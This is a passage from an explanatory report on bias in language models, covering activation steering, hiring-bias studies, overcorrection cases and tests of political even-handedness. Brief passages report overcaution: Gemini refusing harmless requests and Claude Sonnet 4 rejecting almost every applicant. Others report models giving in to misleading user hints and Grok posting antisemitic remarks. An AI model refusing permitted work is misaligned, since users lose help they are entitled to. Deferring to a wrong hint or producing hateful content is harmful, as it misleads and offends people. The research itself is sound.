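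Karvonen and Marks had better results when they took directions from artificial examples and applied them to real CVs. Their models were several times larger, and they edited every layer and every word, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt. Either difference could explain why only Karvonen and Marks's correction carried over.

### Subtracting a direction, and what it costs

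Steering, described earlier as a correction for toxic text, subtracts a fixed amount of a direction from every input. In the example above, subtracting 1 would move the group averages from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Steering is therefore poorly suited to removing a difference between groups. It is better for a tendency that a developer wants to reduce in every answer, such as giving in to a misleading hint.

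*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven biases of this kind in five models. For one bias, the cue is the user's remark "I think the answer is (C)" when C is wrong. The researchers found the direction that separates cases where the model followed the cue from cases where it did not, then subtracted some of that direction while the model answered. For each model, they subtracted the amount that corrected the most errors while preserving at least 90% of the answers that were already right.

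The edit corrected 7–20% of the errors that the hints had caused and kept 90–98% of the answers that the model had got right despite a hint. For Mistral, it corrected 13.2% of the errors but made 9.6% of the right answers wrong, so it would produce a net gain only if hints misled the model on more than about 42% of the questions it could otherwise answer. For Gemma, that threshold is 14%. On questions with no hint, the edit made 2–6% of correct answers wrong, so a developer would not want to leave it on all the time. The models had to answer with a single letter, and a pilot experiment suggested that the direction is much weaker when they reason first.

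Steering has other side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one often changed many others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that, in the two models it tested, no steering method offered a better balance of benefits and side effects than a plain instruction. For racial bias in Gemma, however, Nguyen and Tan found that instructions did far more harm than averaging. The best method evidently depends on the model and the task, so a developer has to compare methods on the intended use.

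### What would prove that a bias is gone?

An edit can remove all the bias that one measure detects and leave the rest. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this with word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the "he"–"she" direction from words that are not gendered by definition, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender before the edit and trained a classifier on the edited embeddings of 1,000 of them. It predicted the original lean of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the edit and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.5% after a different debiasing method, which concentrated gender information in one number that users could drop.

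The information survived because the edit barely changed which words were close together. "Nurse" was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had the same bias before the edit.

But a classifier's success shows only that the information is available, not that a model uses it in decisions. For most uses, it is better to test the decisions directly, and the form of the test matters a great deal.

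Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with direct questions about groups, which GPT-4 handled well. For example, when a question gave too little information to tell which person was at fault, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave eight models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels beside each word. They found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one answer, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

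They also asked for decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet it tended to pick Ben to lead a management workshop and Julia to lead a wedding workshop. Bias was weaker when the model considered one person at a time, which is consistent with the dialect study.

Word lists measure prejudice imperfectly, since "black" and "white" are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that fine-tuning reduced open racial bias but raised the share of negative words paired with "black" from 64% to 91%, where 50% would be unbiased. When the prompts included names that suggested race, the fine-tuned models showed less bias. According to the paper, these models treat the ambiguous words as colours and so do not apply whatever they have learned about avoiding racism.

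A model can even pass or fail the same test without any change to its parameters. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
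| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, but the Claude row compares one model with reasoning on and off. Claude's parameters must still contain the association when the score is 0.18, because the association returns when reasoning is off. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause". This suggests that reasoning makes the model apply what it has learned about stereotypes and does not weaken word associations in general.

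No set of tests can prove that a bias is gone, because an untested prompt format may bring it back. A developer can make a claim of removal more credible by repeating a correspondence test with single applicants and with pairs, with names and with subtler clues, and with reasoning on and off. The results should include acceptance rates and a comparison with a random edit, since both exposed false successes in the race-subspace study.

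Removing all bias from a model may not be desirable. Bai and colleagues warn that a model with no biased associations might be "race-blind" and unable to recognise a stereotype when a user needs it to.

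## Does correcting a bias create the opposite one?

A correction can overshoot. The model may begin to favour the group it used to disfavour, or it may stop recognising differences between groups that matter to a question. Tests of recent chatbots have found both patterns. In hiring studies, many models prefer women and Black applicants to equally qualified men and White applicants, though the gaps vary greatly with the task and sometimes reverse. It is less clear that corrections caused these preferences, because the studies compare different models, not one model before and after a correction.

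### How a correction goes too far

Suppose a model recommends White applicants for sales jobs more often than equally qualified Black applicants, with a gap of 6 percentage points. Its developers train it on sales applications until the gap disappears. The model could pass their test by learning to ignore race, but it could pass equally well by learning to raise every Black applicant's chances by 6 points. A fixed bonus like this goes wrong wherever the original gap was a different size:

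| Job | White applicants' lead before | White applicants' lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 0 |
| Nursing | 1 | −5 |
| Law | 10 | 4 |

In nursing, a small gap became a larger one in the opposite direction after the correction. A developer who tests only sales jobs will see no gap. Averaging the three jobs doesn't help much either, because Black applicants then lead by only a third of a point.

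The problem gets worse if the test counts only gaps that hurt Black applicants. A 10-point bonus would then pass in all three jobs, even though it would put Black applicants 9 points ahead in nursing and 4 ahead in sales. The midpoint edit described earlier avoids this in principle, because it is designed to bring the gap to zero whatever the original gap was.

Fine-tuning examples that mostly reward favourable judgements of one group could teach a model to favour that group, though not by a fixed number of points. The model might then favour the group even where it had little bias to begin with.

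### When a hiring test becomes more realistic

Karvonen and Marks found the best-known example of models that look fair in a simple test but show the opposite of the expected bias in a harder one. They took more than 100 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

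The simple prompts contained little besides the CV and the instruction. The realistic ones added a company's name, job locations and text about its culture from its public careers page. The table shows Black applicants' interview rate minus White applicants' rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means White applicants had the higher rate.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after editing |
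|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | – |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same directions as Meta's. The largest racial gap for a single instruction, rather than the average of four, was about 15 points.

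Asking the commercial models to give brief reasons before answering mostly removed the racial gap, although GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by about 4 points. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, ranging from about 5 to 8 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.

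Part of the change between simple and realistic prompts may come from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test and 40% with Meta's details, and a slight preference changes more decisions when more applicants are near the pass mark. If the applicants' scores follow a bell curve, the same preference would produce a gap about 1.8 times as large at the lower rate. That would raise Mistral's gap from 1.9 points to about 3.5, well short of the 11.6 found with Meta's details, so the details must also have affected the gap in some other way.

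The wording of the instruction had unpredictable effects. One version explicitly forbade both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. Mistral's gap was 4 points with that version, compared with 13 to 15 with the other three versions. But Gemini's gap with the same version was 11 points, among its largest.

### Reasons that do not mention race

A recruiter could miss this kind of bias even after reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They then looked closely at 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4, this time reasoning at length, changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent group changed. None of those explanations mentioned race or gender either.

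In one pair, the same IT specialist with a military background appeared under two names. Tamika Williams got an interview because of her long experience and engineering degree, "despite some format issues". Todd Baker was rejected, partly for an outdated CV format and a lack of experience at technology companies. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

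Editing the models' internal activity worked better than instructions. Karvonen and Marks tried it on the four open models and brought the gap, averaged over the four instructions, below 2.5 points in every setting for both race and gender. Under one of those instructions, one gap was still 5.4 points. They could not edit the commercial models, so nobody knows whether the method would work on them.

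The edit also helped when the name on the CV gave no clue to race. The researchers added membership of an alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured the Howard and Morehouse graduates by up to 7.6 points on average, and an edit derived only from stated groups, names and pronouns reduced this to about 2 points or less. This suggests the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

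But the edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 54% to 67%, above its earlier 59% rate for Black applicants. Closing the racial gap can't explain an increase that large, so the edit must have made the model more lenient in general.

The prompts were also less realistic than they could have been, because they contained a lot about the company's culture but very little about the job. A detailed list of requirements might reduce the influence of a candidate's name on the decision.

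### Do other hiring studies agree?

Earlier studies had found models favouring women and minorities. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model to decide short, hypothetical cases on matters such as hiring and credit. Gaebler and colleagues say the gaps were similar to those in their own study of teaching applications, where models moderately favoured women and minority applicants. Tamkin and colleagues also found that simply telling the model to ignore race and gender worked well, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts.

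Gaebler and colleagues tried several ways to remove the gaps in GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt, added US guidance against discrimination, and replaced the name of the racially diverse Texas school district with the name of a mostly White one in West Virginia. The model still favoured women and minorities each time.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is a much larger test of newer models. It gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, and the model answered yes or no to offering each one a phone interview.

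GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and male names by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap. For comparison, human employers favoured White names by 1.6 points in a field experiment with 108 large American companies.

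Gao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first reversed the bias in the pretraining data and later, as methods improved, brought models closer to neutral. The trend is suggestive, but it starts with a single model, GPT-3.5, which leaned the other way in other studies, including Gaebler and colleagues'. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also summarises JobFair, a 2024 test in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the tasks also differed. If one model can lean either way depending on the task, a reversal between generations is harder to establish.

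The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), in which 20 models chose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each model saw every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 decisions. When Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender but kept the names, the figure fell to 54.1%.

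For undesirable outcomes, such as layoffs and evictions, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. Ethnicity made almost no difference to either kind of decision. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as gender, since the person listed first received 57.2% of the desirable outcomes.

The institute's politics are a reason to read its interpretation of the results carefully, but they don't explain the figures. The design is standard, and Rozado published every prompt and answer. A more important limitation is that language models wrote all the documents, and real applications by men and women may differ in ways that these did not.

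### Results that point the other way

Models can also favour men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a suitable salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

The male and female versions had the same work history but different descriptions, such as an "understanding" professional for a woman and a "technical" one for a man. When Keita and colleagues used identical descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording of the descriptions, which may suggest different kinds of work.

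These results don't necessarily contradict the studies of interviews. A salary estimate is partly a prediction about a world in which men earn more on average, whereas a decision to interview someone is a judgement of merit. A model could favour a woman for an interview and still predict that she would accept less money. An employer that uses one model for both tasks could end up with opposite biases at two stages of hiring.

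Looking at race and gender separately can also hide a gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit using more than 360,000 CVs, in which Jiafu An and colleagues found that leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. If the two effects were the same size, a comparison of all Black and all White applicants would show no difference.

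Some legal complaints also concern the older kind of bias. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, whose AI software screens job applications for many large employers, to face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The court has not decided whether the claims are true.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

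Equal treatment can be a mistake in law as well as in medicine. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that bans employees from wearing headwear. US law generally requires the shop to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, so a model that treats the two the same gives bad legal advice.

The researchers wrote eight sets of questions, 16,000 in all. Half of the questions call for a distinction between groups and half call for equal treatment. Suppose there are N questions where the groups differ and the model gets A of them right. It also claims a difference on F of the questions where it should treat the groups alike. Its two scores are:

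difference awareness = A / N

context awareness = A / (A + F)

For example, a model might be asked 1,000 questions where groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. If it correctly identifies 600 of the real differences and invents 200 others, its difference awareness is 0.60 (600 of 1,000) and its context awareness is 0.75 (600 of 800). If an instruction to avoid bias halves both counts, to 300 and 100, context awareness stays at 0.75 but difference awareness falls to 0.30. The model now reports fewer differences, real or false, but is no better at telling them apart.

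Real models showed a similar weakness. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but rarely more than 0.75 on the new ones. A model that ignored group differences entirely could pass 32 of the 37 earlier fairness tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed. More capable models had better context awareness but not better difference awareness.

The team then tried four instructions against bias on three larger models, and nearly all of them lowered difference awareness. In one case, a model's answer about an occupation changed from the correct one, that women were overrepresented, to the incorrect one, that neither gender was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered context awareness.

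Half of the question sets depend on contested values. They ask, for example, whether to make more effort to recruit Black Americans to an occupation, or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Somebody who believes in treating everyone alike could reject the expected answers, so a low score may reflect disagreement rather than a failure to recognize relevant differences between groups. The factual questions are better evidence. Instructions against bias had a smaller effect on those, but still generally made the answers worse, except in a set about asylum claims.

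The models may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. In its method, a model first identifies the relevant differences and then decides. This gave better results than asking for the answer in one step, across four sets of tests and ten models. Developers may therefore be able to reduce this problem without retraining.

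### Failing to notice race

Blindness to race can also let a stereotype survive. *Aligned but Blind* compared Llama 3 70B before and after fine-tuning. Agreement with openly racist statements fell from 50% to 8%, but the model became more likely to pair the word "black" with negative words.

The researchers used smaller versions of Llama 3 to find out how the models interpreted "black" and "white". They copied the internal activity for these words into a new question, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activity from the fine-tuned model pushed the answer towards colour, while activity from the base model left both readings about equally likely.

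The researchers then made the fine-tuned model more aware of race. Replacing its activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a prompt clearly about race cut the share of negative pairings with "black" from 97% to 71%. Further fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated both words as racial terms cut it to 42% (50% would be unbiased). This fine-tuning also reduced the model's agreement with openly racist statements. However, the example answers were often about racial inequality, so the model may have learned to talk about unfairness and not just to notice race.

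This seems to conflict with Karvonen and Marks's finding that hiding race from a model reduces bias, but the difference between the tasks explains the results. A name on a CV indicates which group an applicant belongs to, and hiding that information stops it from affecting the decision. In the word test, the fine-tuned model apparently did not detect that the words could refer to race.

Both kinds of overshoot may be present in the same model. When the researchers replaced the words "black" and "white" with names that suggest race, the fine-tuned 70B model paired the Black names with negative words 38.5% of the time. They describe this as less bias, but by their own standard 50% means no bias, so the result favours Black people.

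### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

The best-known public example is Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's feature for making pictures of people, three weeks after launching it. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company did so because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers, and users also complained that it refused to draw White people.

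Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan on two causes. Google's attempt to make Gemini show a wide range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not ...". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Variety makes sense in a picture of a doctor but not in one of German soldiers in 1943, so the first cause closely resembles the fixed correction in the invented hiring example.

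Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a less certain case. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had told it days earlier not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The company later blamed a different, outdated instruction that led Grok to copy the tone of other users' posts, and said the underlying model was not at fault (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*).

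The Grok incident was an overcorrection for excessive caution if the first instruction contributed to it, but mainly a software error if xAI's account is complete. Outsiders cannot check either company's explanation without access to the system as it was at the time.

### Overshoot, policy or imitation?

Three explanations could account for the hiring results. Developers may have corrected an older bias too strongly, they may have wanted or tolerated a preference for some groups, or the models may have copied employers who say they want a more diverse workforce.

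The trend that Gao and colleagues found is consistent with overshoot, as is the finding that fine-tuning usually increased benevolence bias in Qwen models. Rozado's results fit less well, because the models' preference for women almost disappeared when the outcome was bad. If the models favored women in general, they should pick men for layoffs about as often as they pick women for promotions.

The opposite bias could also be a deliberate policy. A company whose model disadvantages Black applicants risks a public scandal, while a small bias the other way has attracted less attention, so a developer could decide to overcorrect slightly as a margin of safety. But US employment law also protects White and male applicants, so such a policy would expose the company's customers to lawsuits. It would also be odd for a policy to have almost no effect until somebody adds a description of Meta's culture.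 In the Gemini case, Google's Raghavan said, "This wasn't what we intended," according to Gizmodo (2024), but a company would deny such a policy whether or not it had one.

Karvonen and Marks tested the idea that the models were copying employers. They deleted the part of Meta's text that dealt with diversity, and the gaps stayed about the same, so the gaps don't depend on explicit diversity language in the prompt. But the prompt still included the company's name and phrases such as "Serve everyone", and a model may have learned about Meta's past hiring policies from its training data. Gaebler and colleagues changed the school district and found further evidence against the idea that models simply respond to the employer, although they tested this on only one model.

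A comparison of two studies suggests that a company's name alone has little effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' test and by 8.4 points in Karvonen and Marks's test with Meta's details. Both sets of prompts named real companies, but only Karvonen and Marks's included text about company culture and an instruction against bias, either of which could have increased the gap. The CVs and jobs also differed, so this finding is tentative and needs further research.

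The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | When the employer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Favours White and male applicants | Gap closes, then reverses | Largest reversal where the original gap was smallest |
| Intended policy | Could lean either way | Moves towards the developer's target | Little change |
| Copying employers | Already favours Black and female applicants at some companies | Little change | Follows the employer's reputation |

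None of the hiring studies tested one model before and after a correction. *Aligned but Blind* did, but it used word pairs and statements instead of job applications. A better experiment could use Olmo 3, whose intermediate versions are public. Researchers could give each version the same CVs and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They could also vary the employer, using some invented companies with no reputation, and run each prompt with and without an instruction to avoid bias.

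They could also repeat the fine-tuning after removing every example that mentions race or gender. If the preference for Black and female applicants disappeared, those examples were probably responsible, and reading them would help show whether the people who wrote them had asked for that preference. If it remained, the cause would more likely be the pretraining data or a general habit of giving socially approved answers.

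## Can a model be trained to be politically even-handed?

Developers can train a model to meet a particular definition of political even-handedness, and some recent models come close. But a model that meets one definition can fail another, and people who disagree about politics often disagree about what a fair answer is.

### Three targets

Researchers and developers mostly aim for one of three things:

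- **Giving both sides.** The model presents the main arguments on a contested question and does not choose between them.
- **Matching public opinion.** The model's answers reflect what people in a particular country think.
- **Treating mirrored requests alike.** If one user wants an essay defending a policy and another wants an essay attacking it, both get equally good help.

The question "Should the United States abolish the death penalty?" shows how these targets differ. To give both sides, a model would set out the case for and against abolition. To match public opinion, it would have to lean towards keeping the death penalty. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup polls cited in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post test (Schaul, 2026). The third target cannot be applied to a single question, so a tester would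 have to request one essay for abolition and another against it, then compare them.

Suppose that 55% of the public wants to keep the death penalty. Three invented models would do as follows:

| Answer to the question | Essays on request | Both sides | Public opinion | Mirrored requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives both cases | Equally good | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Argues for keeping it 55% of the time | Better for keeping it | Fail | Pass | Fail |
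| Always argues for abolition | Equally good | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The third model would strike many people as plainly biased, yet it passes a test that uses only mirrored requests.

Public opinion is the easiest of these targets to check against data. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT's values with those of the average American and found a "concerning misalignment". But a model that matched American opinion on the death penalty would be at odds with countries that abolished it long ago. Its answers would also have to change whenever the polls did.

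### When balance conflicts with accuracy

Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher whom Schaul interviewed, separates questions with a known answer, such as what the speed of light is, from most political questions, which require people to add their values to the facts. Many questions have both a factual and a moral part. The death penalty, for example, raises the factual question of whether executions deter murder and the moral question of whether a state may execute anyone. It makes sense for a model to give both sides on the moral part, but it should report the evidence on the factual part, even if that evidence favours one side.

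Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a difficult case. The question divides voters, but scientists have answered it, and a model that gave each side equal weight, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", would mislead people.

The other targets have the same problem. A majority can be wrong about a fact. Mirrored requests can go wrong when they ask for the research behind each of two opposing claims. Anthropic's test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes such requests and checks whether the two answers have similar "strength of evidence". A model could therefore lose points for correctly reporting that one claim has weaker evidence, although Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate on every topic.

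A model can also offer balance where few people want it. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several viewpoints 69% of the time, although the researchers thought these questions called for a direct answer.

### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. One reason is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate view is still a view and neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Another is that staying out of a dispute helps whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and people's intentions are hidden.

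They also describe some technical obstacles. Training data and human raters have political biases, and because a model samples its words by probability, it can be neutral on average and still give some slanted answers.

Being unable to confirm that a model is neutral doesn't show that it isn't. The argument about staying silent is stronger, but it is hard to turn into a rule for a chatbot that people use all over the world, because silence favors existing law, which varies by place. For example, silence about the death penalty helps its supporters in Texas, where it is legal, and its opponents in France, where it is banned.

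Fisher and colleagues discuss the reply that people may be able to justify a rule neutrally, even if its effects are never neutral. A developer could defend presenting both sides without claiming that either has the better way of life. The developer's critics would still have to accept tolerance as a shared value, and some would not.

Fisher and colleagues' own conclusion is milder than their title. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

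| Applies to | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refuse | Withholds useful information |
| One answer | Offer related facts without answering directly | Frustrates users, and the choice of facts can imply a view |
| One answer | Present all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody must decide what is reasonable |
| One answer | Label a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
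| One model | Answer every user alike | Ignores what individual users need |
| One model | Reflect each user's own views | May reinforce those views |
| One model | Publish the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| All models | Offer models with different slants | Confusing, and most models currently lean the same way |

Some of these methods are incompatible. A model cannot give everyone the same answers and also reflect each user's views, so a developer still has to choose between them.

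The researchers also tested how models handled 150 political opinion questions in various wordings. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. Llama 3.3 took a side without saying so in 8% of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 21%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and in a small check its agreement with human readers was 75%. Even so, the results suggest that by early 2025 developers had trained some models to give both sides.

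### How slanted do answers seem to users?

To avoid deciding for themselves what counts as slanted, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked a representative sample of 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to political questions. The respondents saw nearly all of the 24 models as leaning left. Democrats did too, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as partisan.

In a Stanford Graduate School of Business example, one model wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness". It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and users saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality. With that instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and wrote that American states remain divided on the issue.

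Hall, one of the study's researchers, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even over ones that matched their own party's position. Fisher and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. Both findings could be true if people rate balance highly when they judge a single answer but enjoy agreement over a longer conversation.

Asking users is a good way to find out whether a model seems fair to the public. It cannot show that an answer is complete, because users will not notice that an argument is missing if none of them has heard of it. It also ties neutrality to where Americans currently place the political centre.

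### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, Schaul put more than two dozen questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul then read the answers and recorded whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

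| Model | Developer | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in just one answer. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy, a single-payer health system and electing the president by popular vote. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources.

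With about 30 questions, a figure such as 43% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank Claude, Grok and Arya. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, however, is far too large to be chance. Schaul asked every question five times and had another model sort the answers. That model agreed with Schaul's own labels 98% of the time, and the shares stayed fairly stable.

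The 30-word limit is the most debatable part of the design. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context. A short limit may lead a model to pick one side when it would otherwise cover both. But Gemini fit both sides into 30 words almost every time, so the limit alone doesn't explain one-sided answers. The limit may instead show which arguments a model puts first, which matters to people who want a quick answer.

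The test also used the companies' developer interfaces with Schaul's own instructions, so it left out the instructions the companies add to their consumer chatbots. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers.

The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a lack of right-leaning arguments is not necessarily a fault. This objection may apply to some questions, but not to the electoral college or taxes on the wealthy, where the disagreement is largely about values.

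### Do other tests agree?

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a larger study from Sweden, had different results for OpenAI's models. It tested six models in Swedish before the country's September 2026 election, using 77 kinds of writing task, such as essays and short blog posts, on 107 political issues. The researchers classified each of about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal it discussed, then compared the results with the parties' positions.

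According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models favoured no single party and were often near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok was the exception, with clearly different positions on migration, crime and gender.

The middle of Swedish politics may be left of centre by American standards, which could explain why most models looked more moderate in Sweden. That does not explain the result for GPT, because the researchers judged whether a text was neutral before they compared it with any party. GPT could write at greater length in the Swedish test, and the two tests used different versions of it. Either difference could explain its result.

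In February and March 2026, a Danish study required models including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral to take positions on statements from online tests that match Danish voters with candidates. The researchers' conclusion is the title of the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). This need not contradict the Swedish findings, since a model can write balanced articles and still lean one way when it has to agree or disagree.

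Other studies mostly found a lean in the same direction. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real votes in parliament. The models were left-leaning or centrist and were biased against right-wing conservative parties. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that in a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

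The size of the lean is much less certain than its usual direction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave a well-known political quiz to eight open models in 14 languages and varied the wording, answer format and order of options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and format all strongly affected the results. A single percentage for a model's political bias therefore means little unless the exact test is reported with it.

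### How OpenAI measures bias

OpenAI's test comes closest to measuring whether a model gives both sides. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one version includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and another includes "our country is being invaded".

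Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

In October 2025, the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Bias was low on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

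OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics, as OpenAI acknowledges. If one answer in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean 10% of the political answers were biased.

OpenAI uses the test to find faults and plan "targeted behavioral fixes", but describes the training only in general terms. The overall score combines slants in both directions, so a lower score does not show whether a model has moved left or right.

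### How Anthropic measures it and trains against it

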